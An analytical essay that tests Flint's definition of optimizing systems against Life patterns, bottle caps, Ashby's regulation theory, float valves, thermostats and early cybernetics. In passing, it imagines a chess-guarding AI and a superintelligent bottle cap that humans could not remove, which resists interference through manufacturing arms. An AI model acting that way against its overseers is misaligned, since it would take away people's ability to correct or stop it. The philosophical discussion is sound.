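A *property* P is a set of patterns and corresponds to Flint's target set. A run of the game *achieves* P if the board is in P at some step, and *fixes* P if the board is in P at every step from some point on. A pattern p is *robust for P within a set of contexts C* if the run starting from c(p) achieves P for every c in C. The *basin of attraction* of p and P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. This basin contains surroundings for the agent, whereas Flint's contains states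 of the whole system.

This definition represents perturbations by varying the context. For example, one context might contain a glider that will hit p after fifty steps. The paper calls this an *embedded* perturbation because it comes from inside the game, not from someone changing a cell from outside.

They also fix C and look for the smallest P for which a pattern is robust. Suppose each context contains a different still pattern, too far from the block for either to affect the other. Every context then gives a different final board, so P needs as many members as there are contexts. If the contexts instead contain gliders that an eater can absorb, P needs only one member, the board with the eater alone. The block's result resembles the capped bottle's, where 1,024 starting configurations led to 1,024 final ones. But the block and the eater are in different contexts here, and an eater in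 the block's contexts would need a P just as large.

### Changing one cell

If we delete one cell of a block, each of the other three still has two live neighbours and survives. The missing cell has exactly three live neighbours, so it comes alive again at the next step.

Adding a live cell directly beside the block, by contrast, destroys it. The two block cells that touch the new cell now have four live neighbours each and die, while two nearby dead cells come alive. The pattern then shrinks from five live cells to three, then two, then none.

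We can work out every other single change the same way. In the table, the inner ring is the twelve cells that touch the block, and the outer ring is the twenty cells around those. A boat (five live cells) and a beehive (six live cells) are patterns that don't change from one step to the next.

| Cell changed | Number of such cells | What the board becomes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | Block | 1 |
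| Inner ring, beside the block | 8 | Empty | 4 |
| Inner ring, at a corner | 4 | Boat | 1 |
| Outer ring, in line with the block's rows or columns | 8 | Beehive | 2 |
| Outer ring, next to a corner | 8 | Empty | 5 |
| Outer ring, at a corner | 4 | Block | 1 |
| Anywhere farther away | All the rest | Block | 1 |

Of the 36 changes within the outer ring, 28 destroy the block, and 16 of those leave no live cells. Some of the 28 add a cell that doesn't touch the block. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) reports the same counts for a block on a 6-by-6 board whose opposite edges join.

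### Whether regrowth makes the block more than a cap

A block does something that a capped bottle can't, because a cell deleted from it comes back.

With the rest of the board empty, the block's four cells can be in 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Five of these lead to a complete block: the complete block itself and the four with one cell missing. The other eleven have at most two live cells and lead to an empty board. If the target is a complete block, the target set has one configuration and the basin has five, so the narrowing is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An ordinary bottle cap scored 0 on the same measure.

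Taken literally, Flint's definition makes a block on an empty board an optimizing system, though a very weak one. The post's answer of "no" is defensible only as a judgement about degree. A ball in a small dent on a hillside seems a closer comparison than a bottle cap, because the ball rolls back after a slight nudge but not after a harder one.

The block does nothing to repair itself, since the rule that brings back the missing cell applies everywhere on the board. But this doesn't disqualify it under Flint's definition, which counts a ball rolling downhill as an optimizing system even though the ball does nothing to make itself roll.

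Life does contain a strict counterpart to the cap. In 1972 Conway asked whether there is a stable pattern whose only predecessor is itself, ignoring debris that dies out some distance away. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*, Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo found one in 2022. It contains a 22-by-28-cell region that can be on the board only if it was there one step earlier. The smallest stable pattern of this kind that LifeWiki lists has 154 live cells.

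If someone changes a cell that such a region needs, the region can never reappear in that place, because it can be there at any later step only if it was there at the step before. The same is true of the capped bottle once a molecule is outside.

### Whether the post's definition can register it

Instantiation always starts with a complete block inside a ring of dead cells, and only the cells beyond the ring vary, so no context contains a block with a cell missing. Such a block is also hard to produce later. Each cell of the block has three live neighbours within the block, so it dies only if another live cell appears next to it, and that cell has other effects. For example, a live cell diagonally next to a corner of the block kills the corner cell, but two other cells come alive and the result is a boat.

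We could get around this by taking the three remaining cells as the agent. That three-cell pattern is robust for "a block alone on the board" within the empty context. But this is a fact about the three-cell pattern, and we would have to combine four such facts to show that a block recovers from any single deletion. Under the definition, the block itself still doesn't count as able to recover this way.

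The authors acknowledge this limit. They write that an alternative definition could include changes made while the game is running, and one of them adds in the comments that some outside perturbations probably can't be represented as embedded ones. Deleting a single cell of a block seems likely to be one of these.

The word "achieves" causes a separate problem. Suppose P is the set of boards that contain a block where someone has just put it. Every board c(p) is in P before the game takes a step. The block is therefore robust for P in every context, including one in which a glider destroys it a hundred steps later. The same argument applies to any pattern, as the post points out. If we require the run to *fix* P instead, the block qualifies only in contexts where it lasts. The post mentions this option and notes that the two versions agree for any property that a board never loses once it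 has it.

### Stray cells and the empty board

A lone live cell far from the block dies in one step and leaves the block alone on the board. Such a cell can be in infinitely many places, so the basin for "a block alone on the board" contains infinitely many contexts, while the target is a single board. By this reasoning, the block is an optimizing system after all, for a reason unrelated to regrowth.

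The authors found this problem through the empty board, which their post first gave as an example of an optimizing system because small groups of live cells die out on it. (The groups have to be very small, since three cells in an L become a block and three in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever.) They later realized that such groups also die out in the empty parts of any other finite pattern. If the empty board counts for this reason, every finite pattern does, which they called "not very interesting". They corrected the post.

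A commenter accepted the result and suggested a way to make sense of it. In the commenter's example, people go about their business on Earth while two planets, 20 light-years away, fall toward each other. The universe as a whole tends toward a state in which the planets have collided, whatever the people do. The commenter would divide this universe into two systems that don't affect each other before the collision, and judge each one separately.

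If we do the same on a Life board, stray cells in the distant empty region die out, and the block has no part in this. We had to treat the capped bottle the same way when its water became level after a shake but the lost water didn't return. This seems better than dropping the empty board as an example, because the definition of robustness hasn't changed and still credits every finite pattern with the deaths of cells far away from it.

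The post treats a pattern as more of an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller, so the size of the basin matters, but it leaves open how to measure size. Counting contexts can't separate a block from an empty board, because both have infinitely many contexts in which a stray cell dies harmlessly.

### Surviving a collision

Another commenter asked whether the block would be an optimizing system if it were robust to added cells and collisions. The authors replied that it would be, for instance if it could survive a glider collision, as the eater does.

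An eater survives less than this suggests. The post originally said it could handle any spaceship (a moving pattern) traveling toward it. The authors revised the example after a commenter objected that an eater handles only gliders on one particular diagonal, and perhaps only if they arrive at the right point in their cycle of shapes. A commenter who knows Life well wrote that a pattern called Eater 2 can absorb gliders on four adjacent diagonals. Staggered copies of another pattern, the Highway Robber, can form a wall against gliders from one direction, but two gliders too close together on the same diagonal defeat it.

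The same commenter proposed a pattern that could survive any single glider. Its outer wall would collapse predictably when hit, and machinery inside would then build a new one. The repair would be so slow that a second glider could destroy the pattern even if it arrived a million steps after the first.

Surviving collisions is also a doubtful criterion, because a still pattern in a relative of Life can do it. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (Martínez, Adamatzky and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly two live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two to five. Activity in this game usually spreads without limit. But the paper describes a still pattern, 6 cells by 6, that reportedly survives any perturbation, including a collision with a glider. A box made of these patterns contained the growth from two gliders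 colliding inside it, and its interior stayed undisturbed when gliders collided outside. The paper uses such walls to build channels for logic circuits.

An indestructible wall meets the condition given for the block, but it is even more like a bottle cap, because it keeps things in or out just by being rigid. The eater differs in its effect on the rest of the board. After an eater has absorbed a glider, the board is the same as if the glider had never been there, whereas an explosion next to an indestructible wall leaves the wall unchanged but the space around it full of live cells.

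So whether the board returns to one state matters more than whether the pattern survives. The post's definition makes this distinction if the target is "this pattern alone on the board". An eater reaches that target when a suitable glider hits it, but the wall doesn't reach it after the explosion.

### How many patterns recover

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested many patterns that can maintain or restore themselves. They perturbed the patterns in various ways and concluded that resilience is rare, although some structural features improve it.

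According to a reader's notes, *Resilient Life* tested patterns by adding one or two live cells or killing one or two, then checking whether the result was identical to the original, whether it was larger, and how much the two overlapped. Most changes after a perturbation ended within two steps. Patterns with about half of their cells alive seemed more resilient, but symmetry didn't help. A still pattern that ranked high on one measure rarely ranked high on the others, and none was the most resilient to more than one type of perturbation.

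The block recovers from all four single deletions, but from none of the six double deletions and none of the twelve single additions that touch it. Measures of recovery can also disagree. When an added cell turns the block into a five-cell boat, the two patterns aren't identical, but they share three cells, so their cosine similarity is 3/√(4 × 5), or about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

Most other common patterns are even more fragile. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas counted the single-cell changes that turn each of nine common patterns into something else on an unlimited board. The block has 28 such changes. The counts ranged from 25, for the blinker (a flipping row of three cells) and a small still pattern called the tub, to 52, for a still pattern called the pond.

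A pattern that recovered from any single-cell change would be more impressive. The commenter who described Eater 2 said it was an open problem whether such a pattern exists. The empty board does recover, because a lone live cell dies, so the question is about patterns with live cells.

Nobody seems to have found one since. In March 2025, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas still presented the problem as the main challenge for their version of the game, in which single cells change at random after a pattern has settled. They looked for *immortal* patterns, which never turn into anything else, and immortal sets, whose members turn only into one another. Starting from a block on boards with joined edges, they followed every pattern that repeated single-cell changes could produce. They found 9 patterns on a 5-by-5 board and 513,875 on a 10-by-10 board. None was immortal or belonged to an immortal set, so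 with enough random changes they all become the empty board.

These boards are too small to rule out a larger pattern that repairs itself. The commenter suggested a machine that clears the area around it and builds copies of itself there, so that surviving copies could replace destroyed ones. Each copy would only have to succeed often enough for their number to grow. But the clearing methods don't work on every arrangement of debris, and the commenter didn't know whether a machine could clear enough space before it hit something that destroyed it.

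## A guard who only keeps things as they are

Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle because the bottle's basin is no larger than its target set. A commenter on his essay thought that requiring a larger basin achieved little and needlessly excluded goals of keeping things as they are. The commenter gave the example of a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible. Once something disturbs the pieces, the AI no longer has any goal involving them.

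Suppose this AI has cameras, a robot arm and years to prepare. It catches a cat that jumps at the table, talks a visitor out of touching the pieces, and braces the table before an earthquake. Most people would call it an optimizer. But if a piece still falls over, the AI does not pick it up. No configuration with a piece out of place leads back to the chosen position, so the basin is no larger than the target. The basin is probably a little smaller, because if someone breaks the AI while the pieces are in place, the cat will eventually knock them over.

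A second AI that also put fallen pieces back would meet the definition. The two AIs would behave identically until the first accident. Flint's answer therefore depends on what each would do after an accident, even if both are good enough at their job to prevent every one.

For many ordinary goals, nobody can undo a failure, so they have the same structure as the first AI's goal, even though its indifference sounds contrived. A bodyguard can't revive a dead client. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes survival in a similar way, using the example of a cat attacking a mouse. Some of the mouse's possible states count as "living mouse", whether it has two ears or one, and others don't, such as being a solution of amino acids in the cat's blood. The mouse survives if the attack takes it from one living state to another. Ashby points out that survival in this sense is just the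 stability of a set of states. Dead mice don't come back to life, so a mouse running from a cat fails Flint's definition if the target is "alive".

Flint could reply that both the mouse and the AI are optimizing systems for other targets. If someone turns the AI's cameras to the wall, it turns them back, so the system converges on "pieces in place and cameras on the table". But the shaken bottle also converged on "all the water inside, with a level surface", and only the surface recovered when we perturbed the two parts separately. Likewise, if we perturb the pieces and the cameras separately, only the cameras recover. The AI would then count as an optimizer of where its cameras point, even though the main thing it does is protect the chess set.

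The commenter preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, as others in the discussion had suggested. One of them gave the example of a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed they reach, they will try to go faster, so no set of states can serve as the target. The chess AI's utility could be the number of days that the position lasts. This represents its goal well, but it doesn't distinguish the AI from a bottle cap, since water under a cap also stays in place for many days. To tell them apart, we would have to ask how long each arrangement lasts when something goes wrong, which depends on what goes wrong.

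### A cap that defends its place

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle and equipped with manufacturing arms. Humans couldn't expect to get it off. The commenter considered this cap an optimizer and suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap by staying on in a much larger set of environments, including ones where somebody is working against it.

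This proposal doesn't require anything to return to a target, so it would include the chess AI. In reply, someone asked how to count and weight the circumstances, and remarked that boulders do better than people at some tasks in the circumstances likely to arise. Staying in a mountain pass for a year might be such a task, since the boulder will almost certainly still be there, while a sentry needs food and may fall ill or desert.

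The weights matter for caps too. Suppose a bottle can face a thousand kinds of disturbance, and an ordinary cap withstands ten of them while the superintelligent cap withstands them all. If every kind counts equally, the ordinary cap succeeds in 1% of circumstances and the superintelligent one in 100%. But if those ten kinds make up 99.9% of the disturbances bottles face, the ordinary cap succeeds 99.9% of the time, almost as often as the superintelligent one.

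We can still rank these two caps without weights because, as the commenter noted, the superintelligent cap stays on wherever the ordinary one does. The boulder and the sentry can't be ranked this way, because only the boulder can last a winter without food and only the sentry can persuade a road crew to leave the pass alone.

Even where such a ranking exists, it may have nothing to do with optimization. A steel cap welded to its bottle stays on in every circumstance where a plastic one does, and in many others, but it is no closer to being an optimizer. The kind of disturbance might matter more than the number. A commenter on Flint's essay recalled that Dennett distinguishes random perturbations from adversarial ones and considers a system more agentic if it withstands more kinds. A welded cap does badly against an adversary, because a thief who can't twist it off can saw through it, whereas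 the superintelligent cap would presumably have prepared for that.

### Adding the threats to the configuration space

A more direct way to fit the chess AI into Flint's definition is to include approaching threats in the configuration space. When the AI stops a cat, "pieces in place, cat near" leads to "pieces in place, no cat near". Some configurations outside the target then lead into it, as the definition requires.

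Suppose we record whether the pieces are in place and which of seven kinds of threat, if any, is near. This gives 2 × 8 = 16 configurations, and the target is the one with the pieces in place and no threat. If the AI can repel all seven threats, eight configurations lead to the target and the narrowing is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it can repel only three, four configurations lead to the target and the narrowing is 2 bits.

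A capped bottle does as well as the weaker AI. When someone shakes a half-full bottle, water splashes up toward the neck, hits the cap and falls back. So "all the water inside, splash heading for the neck" leads to "all the water inside, no splash". If the cap copes with a shake, a knock and a dry wind but not with four other threats, it also scores 2 bits. If we then count a hundred strengths of shake as separate threats, the same cap scores 6.7 bits.

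A single molecule of vapour that heads for the opening also bounces off the cap. It soon hits the bottom of the bottle and heads back up, so the vapour never settles into a state where no molecule is heading for the opening. This is hardly a reason to exclude the cap from the definition and keep the AI, since a cat can come back too.

We could exclude the cap by perturbing the two parts of its target separately, as before, because the splash subsides but the lost water doesn't return. This would also exclude the AI, because the cat goes away but a fallen piece stays down. Adding threats to the configuration space therefore admits both the cap and the AI, or neither.

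It can also admit an unguarded chess set. Suppose a cat walks past the table, ignoring the pieces. The cat is near at first and then gone, and the pieces are still in place, so the system has reached its target without anyone's help. The cat plays the same role as a dummy variable that resets itself to zero, but it is a real object.

Counting only threats that would have disturbed the pieces if the AI hadn't been there would exclude this case, but it brings back the improvement-based comparison and its problem with backups. It also means the bottle cap counts as an optimizer, since the water would have splashed out of an open bottle.

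### A tortoise's shell and a fencer

Ashby treats defence as a form of regulation. A regulator stands between a source of disturbances and variables that must stay within limits, and it reduces the disturbances' effect on those variables. If an automatic pilot is good at this, the passengers can't tell whether it is gusty outside.

Ashby describes two extremes of regulation. One is a "simple passive block", such as a tortoise's shell or the human skull. The other is the skill of a fencer who wears no armour, watches the opponent closely and parries each attack. Ashby considers them "fundamentally the same", because a fencer who wins has much the same blood volume afterwards as if there had been no duel. One of his exercises lists sunglasses as a regulatory mechanism alongside the reflex that lifts a foot off a sharp stone. He would probably have called a bottle cap a regulator too.

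But his account of regulation also shows how a cap differs from a guard. He presents regulation as a game in which player D makes a move and player R, who knows what it was, replies. A table gives the outcome of each pair of moves as a letter. In one of his tables, D has five moves and R has four.

| R's reply | D plays 1 | D plays 2 | D plays 3 | D plays 4 | D plays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
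| α | b | a | d | d | d |
| β | d | d | a | b | a |
| γ | a | a | a | a | b |
| δ | a | d | a | b | d |

Suppose R wants the outcome to be a. R can get it by playing γ against any of D's first four moves, without looking at which one D made. Only the fifth move requires β instead. A player who always plays γ is like a cap, since one fixed response handles several disturbances. A player who watches for the fifth move and switches to β is more like a guard. If D never makes the fifth move, both of these players win every game.

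Ashby works out how much a regulator's responses have to vary. He measures the *variety* of a set by the logarithm of the number of different things in it. Let V_D be the variety of the disturbances, V_R the variety of the regulator's responses and V_O the variety of the outcomes. If each outcome that a given response can produce comes from k different disturbances, then

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

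When k is 1, no fixed response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The log k term is zero, so the formula becomes what he calls the law of requisite variety. Only variety in the responses can then reduce the variety of the outcomes.

Suppose there are eight disturbances, or 3 bits of variety, and the outcome has to be the same every time. A cap has one fixed response, so V_R is 0. That response has to work against all eight disturbances, so k is 8 and log k is 3 bits. A guard who needs a different response to each disturbance has a k of 1 and a V_R of 3 bits. Both can keep the outcome constant, but the cap does so entirely through log k and the guard entirely through V_R.

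This seems the best available way to separate the chess AI from the cap. It doesn't require fallen pieces to go back into place, and it explains why welding a steel cap to the bottle doesn't help. The welded cap's single response works against more disturbances, which raises k but leaves V_R at zero. Dividing the shakes into a hundred strengths has the same effect.

A player that can vary its response can also pursue a different target. In the table, R could aim for d instead by answering D's first two moves with β and the other three with α. A player that always gives the same reply can get d against at most three of the five moves. Ashby concludes that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control over the outcome. The chess AI already chooses its actions to suit the threat, so it could presumably guard a different position if somebody changed its instructions.

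The test needs some care, because even a plastic cap responds differently to different disturbances in a trivial sense. It pushes back with 1 newton when pressed with 1 newton, and with 2 when pressed with 2. Ashby's diagram of regulation suggests a way to exclude this kind of response, because it has one path by which a disturbance threatens the body and a separate path by which information about the disturbance reaches the regulator. A fencer sees the sword coming, whereas a cap is affected only by the push itself. A separate path can't be a strict requirement, though, because a liver responds to sugar already in the blood.

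We also have to decide what counts as the regulator. Ashby treats the table as the external world, which the regulator has to take as given, and he warns that we may have to redraw the boundaries when we apply the scheme to a real system. We could describe the cap as a player with only one move, or as part of the table. In the second case, the player is the bottle's owner, who puts the bottle back on its shelf or wraps it in a towel as needed.

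The chess AI itself might fail the test. Given years to prepare, it could decide that sealing the chess set in a concrete vault is safest. It would then do nothing about later threats because the concrete is already in place, so the variety of its responses would fall to zero. The AI was certainly optimizing while it planned and built the vault, but whether it is still guarding the pieces depends on what it would do if someone arrived with a drill. A controller that has arranged things so that it no longer needs to act would look passive in any ordinary test, so Filan's inspector would have to send someone with a drill or read the code.

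### An optimum in one step

Another commenter on Flint's essay objected that his definition needs time to pass, since the system has to start in one state and end in another. The commenter's example was a program that minimizes convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl. The program works out a formula for the function's slope and uses algebra to find where the slope is zero. Given 3x² − 12x + 7, it gets a slope of 6x − 12 and returns x = 2. It never makes a guess and gradually improves it. The commenter asked whether there was any argument for not calling this program an optimizer.

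Flint asked why needing time was an objection, and wondered if it just seemed inelegant that nobody could tell from a single moment whether optimization was happening. He found the one-step program fascinating and said he would like to write a whole post about it.

Another reader argued that the program already meets the definition. Before it runs, the part of the computer's memory reserved for the answer could contain any number, and afterwards it contains 2, so many starting configurations lead to the same final one. The program stops being an optimizing system when it finishes, but if it ran in a loop, it would restore the answer whenever anyone overwrote it.

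The first commenter pointed out that the same argument applies to any deterministic program with an output, and asked whether every program was an optimizer. The reader replied, "Pretty much, yes," according to the definition as Flint gives it. The reader thought the one-step program was, if anything, more of an optimizer than one that improves a guess, because it gets to the answer faster. The commenter maintained that it was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and expected a definition to explain that sense.

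This demand is fair, because a program that only writes 2 into memory, over and over, converges on 2 as well as the looped solver does. But the reader had also suggested a better target, which includes the function as part of the system. That target is every pair of a function and a number at which the function is lowest. If someone changes the function to 3x² − 18x + 7, the solver's answer changes to 3, which is correct. The other program still writes 2, so it doesn't converge on this target.

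The solver now differs from the other program the way a guard differs from a cap. The function is the disturbance, the answer is the response, and the slope at the answer is the variable that has to stay at zero. The slope stays at zero because the solver gives different answers to different functions.

However, we could do the same for a program that squares whatever number it receives. It converges on the combinations in which the output is the square of the input, and its output varies with its input too. Its output y even minimizes (y − x²)², where x is the input. But we invented that objective to fit the program, whereas the solver receives its objective as an input and will minimize a different function if we supply one. Flint's definition doesn't distinguish between the two, because it requires only that the system converge, whether or not an objective helped to determine where.

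## Hammers, funnels, float valves and thermostats

If convergence is all that matters, some household equipment belongs to optimizing systems and some doesn't. A hammer left on a bench doesn't move any nails. A nail that sticks out of a board by 2 cm today will stick out by 2 cm next week, so every arrangement of nails leads only to itself. A garden wall keeps sheep on whichever side they started, and a deadbolt stays locked or unlocked, however it was left. All three fail Flint's definition for the same reason as an ordinary bottle cap, which is that different starting states don't converge.

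A funnel passes the test. Suppose someone pours sand into a funnel with a mouth 16 cm across and a spout 1 cm across. The mouth has 256 times the area of the spout, so a grain that could land anywhere in the mouth ends up in a region 1/256 as large, a narrowing of 8 bits. A grain flicked sideways on its way down still comes out of the spout. The funnel is as rigid as the cap, but gravity supplies the energy, as the swimming bacteria did in the tiny fish traps.

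A self-closing door also qualifies as an optimizing system. It swings shut from any angle, using energy its spring stored when someone pushed it open. A door with a spring latch also ends up latched, so some locks are part of optimizing systems, although a deadbolt on its own is not.

### Whether somebody designed it

Design doesn't decide which things pass, as a few undesigned examples show.

| | States converge | States don't converge |
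|---|---|---|
| Somebody designed it | Funnel, self-closing door, float valve, thermostat | Hammer, wall, deadbolt, bottle cap |
| Nobody designed it | Ball in a valley, tree, hollow that collects rain | Rock on a beach, boulder across a path |

Flint writes that optimizing systems "are not something that are designed but are discovered". The Applied Physics Laboratory reader pointed out, as a nitpick, that his first example, a program for finding the square root of two, was obviously designed. Both can be right, because someone who designs a funnel still has to discover a shape that sand will slide down, and sand would also slide down a natural hollow of that shape.

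Philosophers who tried to define goal-directed systems by their behaviour reached the same view. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains that for these theorists a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people although its designer intended something else. They also left intentions out because an intention is itself directed at a goal, so explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intention explains one kind of goal with another.

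### A hammer with a carpenter

With a carpenter in the workshop, the nails converge on the same state, flush with the board, whether they start in a box or half driven. If one bends, the carpenter pulls it out and drives in another. The carpenter, hammer, nails and boards together form an optimizing system, although the hammer has not changed.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) makes the same distinction for a gun. Someone may use a gun for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how the gun works, since a person can also fire it at random.

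In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes people who test how steady a surface is by putting a bowl on it with a marble inside and watching the marble. Bedau argues that the marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system that includes the people, although the marble rolls exactly as it did before. Under Flint's definition, by contrast, the marble and bowl were already an optimizing system with the target "marble at the bottom". Adding the people creates a second, larger system whose target is that they find out how steady the surface is.

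Almost any object can belong to a system of this kind, because almost any object has some possible user. If the carpenter used a stone instead of a hammer, the stone would belong too. We therefore learn little about an object from knowing that it and its user converge.

A more informative test is to remove the user. A hammer drives no nails after the carpenter goes home, but a toilet cistern still refills when the owner of the house is out. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, describes the reverse case, in which the valve fails and somebody has to refill the tank by hand after every flush, adding neither too much nor too little. A working valve replaces a person watching the water, whereas a carpenter using a hammer still has to watch the nail.

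### A cistern with its mark at 20 cm

The float valve dates back at least to the third century BC, when Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, built a water clock that needed a steady flow. Water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one, so he had to keep the water level constant in the vessel that drained into the clock. He used a float connected to a valve, much as a modern toilet does. When the level falls, the float drops and opens the valve to let in more water. As the level rises, the float rises too and closes the valve.

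Suppose the valve shuts completely when the water is 20 cm deep. Let h be the depth in centimetres, and suppose that the shortfall closes at a rate of 0.5 per minute (an invented figure). While h is below 20,

dh/dt = 0.5 × (20 − h).

If the water starts at 5 cm, the shortfall starts at 15 cm and shrinks exponentially, so the depth after t minutes is 20 − 15e^(−0.5t).

| Minutes | Depth in cm |
|---|---|
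| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 |

In this model the water never quite reaches 20 cm, so a sensible target is a depth within 1 cm of that mark, which the water reaches after about 5.4 minutes. If someone scoops out water at five minutes and leaves 12 cm, the depth rises to 19.3 cm over the next five minutes.

Different starting depths also converge. After five minutes, a cistern that starts empty has filled to 18.4 cm and one that starts at 15 cm has filled to 19.6 cm, so the difference has shrunk from 15 cm to 1.2 cm.

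A steady leak is a harder test. If the cistern loses 1 cm a minute, the water settles at 18 cm, where the valve lets in 1 cm a minute. The valve only partly corrects for the leak, so whether the system still reaches its target depends on how wide a target we chose. If the leak takes more than 10 cm a minute, even a wide-open valve can't replace the lost water, and the cistern runs dry.

If someone pours in a bucket of water and raises the depth to 25 cm, the valve stays shut. Water doesn't leave through the valve, so the depth remains 25 cm. Above the 20 cm mark, the valve is as inert as a bottle cap, so the basin for the mark contains every depth below it and none above it.

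Real cisterns deal with this by adding an overflow drain. If its opening is at 22 cm, any greater depth falls to 22 cm and then stays there. The valve and the drain together bring the water into the band between 20 and 22 cm from any starting depth, which neither could do alone. (The drain is hardly a sophisticated device. A pond with a low point in its bank sheds extra water in the same way.)

A one-sided basin doesn't disqualify the valve, because Flint only requires the basin to be larger than the target set. But we have to specify the disturbances before calling the valve robust, since it restores the water level after someone scoops water out but not after someone pours water in.

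A thermostat that controls only a heater has the same limitation, though people notice it less. On a cold day, a house that is too warm loses heat through its walls, so the temperature returns to the setting from above as well as below. In a heatwave, the heater switches off and the house stays hot. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling can return the temperature to the setting from either side in any weather, within the limits of the equipment.

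### Nearly every control system qualifies

The Applied Physics Laboratory reader thought almost any control system would be an optimizing system by Flint's definition. A control system measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value, so the claim covers every working thermostat, cruise control and float valve. The reader asked whether we would then have to call a thermostat an AI system, because Flint draws optimizing systems as a category inside AI systems.

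The mistake the reader found is in the diagram. Flint's examples of optimizing systems include a tree and a ball in a valley, neither of which is an AI system. Optimizing systems and AI systems overlap, but neither category contains the other. Redrawing the diagram to show this would avoid classifying a thermostat as artificial intelligence, without changing the definition of an optimizing system.

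Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so a system can qualify and still be very weak. This is a reply to people who might think a definition of optimization shouldn't apply to a toilet. The funnel is near the bottom of the scale, because it copes with sand that lands off-center but not with a lump that blocks the spout. A float valve copes with someone scooping out water, moderate leaks and changes in water pressure. A thermostat with enough heating and cooling copes with changing weather, open windows and a room full of guests. A person with a thermometer and a toolbox could do all this and also repair the boiler.

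This ordering seems right, but it doesn't explain why a thermostat feels like a different sort of thing from a funnel. A wider, steeper funnel gathers sand from more places, but enlarging it doesn't make it any more like a thermostat.

Retargetability, Flint's measure of whether a microscopic change could redirect a system, separates them better. A scratch on a funnel doesn't change where the sand goes. To redirect the sand, someone has to move the whole funnel or build another one.

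*The Engineering of Purpose* explains that a user can change the water level a float valve maintains by adjusting the float's position on the link to the valve. This small, though not microscopic, change to one part can lower the level from 20 cm to 18 cm. Changing a thermostat's target takes only a turn of the dial or, in a digital model, a few changed bits of memory. The range of targets is narrow in both cases. The valve can be set to any depth the tank can hold, and the thermostat to any temperature on its dial, but no small adjustment would make either of them control humidity. Flint's vase-moving robot can at least target different places around a room.

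A commenter on his essay noticed that people can redirect a system more easily through its sensors than through the parts that act. If someone tampers with the thermistor, which measures temperature, so that it reads 2° too low, the house will settle 2° above the setting on the dial. Damaging the boiler would just make the heating worse, without producing a new target. A float valve can be redirected through its sensor too, but a funnel can't because it has none. A float that has let in some water rides lower, so the cistern has to fill further before the valve shuts.

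But retargetability can't be the whole difference between optimizing and not optimizing. Suppose a funnel has a light flap under the spout that sends the sand into either the left jar or the right one. Moving the flap a few millimetres changes the target completely, yet nobody would think the flap makes the funnel much more of an optimizer. A thermostat permanently set to 20° and sealed in steel is very hard to redirect, but it regulates the room just as well as one with a dial.

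It seems better to treat retargetability as a measure of how easily someone can take control of a system. Flint suggests that changes which redirect a system while keeping it robust "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent".

### Torpedoes, clocks and roulette wheels

Flint's essay reminded another commenter of earlier attempts, inspired by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence on a goal. The best known was the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. He considers the essay central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

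Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They call behaviour *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy, and *passive* if the energy comes directly from outside the thing or stays outside it throughout, as when a bird soars on the wind. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

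"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejects the idea that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed specifically to be purposeless, and a clock runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo, however, is intrinsically purposeful. It uses *negative feedback*, meaning its distance from the goal controls what it does next. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind.

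The funnel fails these conditions, since the sand gets its energy from gravity and no measured error guides it. A thermostat together with its boiler meets them. The float valve is harder to classify, because it uses negative feedback but only controls energy from outside itself, namely the pressure of the water main that fills the cistern. On a literal reading, its behaviour is therefore passive, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. We can avoid this result by counting the water supply as part of the system, as we counted the boiler with the thermostat, but the verdict then depends on where we draw the boundary.

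The cybernetic account also differs from Flint's over machines that pursue a goal without reaching it. Feedback can increase an error if the machine overcorrects. Suppose a heating and cooling system makes each correction 2.5 times too large. A room that is 1° too warm becomes 1.5° too cold, then 2.25° too warm, then about 3.4° too cold, until the equipment reaches its limits. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but swings further past it each time. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The patient clearly has a purpose, but neither the patient's hand nor the badly adjusted thermostat converges, so neither is part of an optimizing system for that target under Flint's definition.

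If we identify a system's goal by what it achieves, we have trouble saying what the goal is when the system never achieves it. Tugby calls this the *problem of failure*. In an example he takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches by a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching alone fits the hypothesis that the cat wants a bird as well as it fits the hypothesis that it wants a mouse. We could instead consider what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the most obvious repairs of this sort either have counterexamples or become empty.

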